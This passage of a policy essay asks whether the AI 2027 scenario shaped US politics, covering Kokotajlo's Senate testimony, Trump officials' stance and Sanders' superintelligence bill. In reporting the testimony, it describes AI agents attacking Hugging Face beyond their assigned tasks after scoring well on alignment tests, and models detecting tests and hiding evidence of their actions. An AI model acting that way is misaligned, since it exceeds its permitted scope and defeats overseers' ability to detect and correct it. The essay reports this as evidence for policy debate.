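On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Humans would then be like the board of directors of a company whose workers were all AIs, he said, and would depend on AI to explain what was going on. The automation of AI research is the central event of *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo did not name either of his scenarios in his five-minute statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had lost confidence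 in the company.

Kokotajlo argued mainly from past events. About a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face even though, by his account, they knew this was outside their assigned tasks, and they had reportedly scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admitted that he barely looked at raw code any more. Kokotajlo expected hidden misbehaviour to become harder to detect, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding evidence of what they have done.

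He asked for more openness, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from AI research, citing recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it. He suggested 10 percent as an example, which would cut their research computing to a fifth of its present level. Progress might slow by less than that if researchers used the remaining computing power more carefully.

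The only race he described was between Anthropic and OpenAI, and he didn't mention China. If critics were right that the China storyline in *AI 2027* had distracted Vance, leaving China out was a sensible change. But it meant he didn't address Vance's question, which any senator worried about China would still want answered.

Scenarios may have helped Kokotajlo less directly, by making him well known enough for senators to invite him, though his career at OpenAI and the summer's incidents were also good reasons to call him. Once there, he used an investigation of a real attack, which was better evidence than a story.

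### The president's course

Much of Washington was alarmed by AI, but Trump wanted to press ahead. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) describes how Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI arms race.

Trump's position predated *AI 2027*. He revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, more than two months before the scenario appeared. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying he wanted to keep America's lead, and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

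The administration's race also differs from the one in the scenario. Several of Trump's advisers don't expect human-level AI soon, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a harmful distraction. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear an AI takeover and may be happy to sell China chips. It is harder to blame *AI 2027* for the policy when the people who supposedly followed it rejected its main premise.

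Max Harms, an early critic of *AI 2027*, objected that it expected the Trump administration to follow a basically sane and predictable AI policy. The record since then is mixed. By spring 2026 the United States and China were reportedly considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. But Bessent had also written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

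### Laws, budgets and neglected risks

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence has not become law. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September that the bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but this had no legal effect because only the president can declare one. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill hadn't moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

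No one has yet traced a law or budget line to an AI scenario. Even if the ban passed, its supporters would cite the incidents and the insiders first as their reasons. By the standard used for the Cold War stories, Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is documented, but any effect on government action is at most plausible.

No one has shown that a scenario led officials to neglect another danger. Sanders has gone further than almost any other American politician in accepting the fear of superintelligence, but he has also addressed AI's economic effects. In October 2025 his office warned in a report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and in the summer of 2026 he proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and use it to fund yearly payments of $1,000 to Americans. He also warned about jobs in his December speech. At the hearing with the *Matrix* clip, members also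 asked about therapy chatbots, eating disorders, electricity and retraining for workers in Ohio.

These examples don't rule out neglect, because Congress can discuss many dangers and still have time to legislate on only one. In September the House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres. To show that a scenario had displaced something better, a researcher would need evidence of what officials would otherwise have done, such as a draft they dropped or money they moved.

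That kind of evidence often takes decades to come out. The British note of the call in which Reagan recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Thatcher became public 29 years later, so the lack of a public memo about *AI 2027* as of 2026 is only weak evidence that nobody wrote one.
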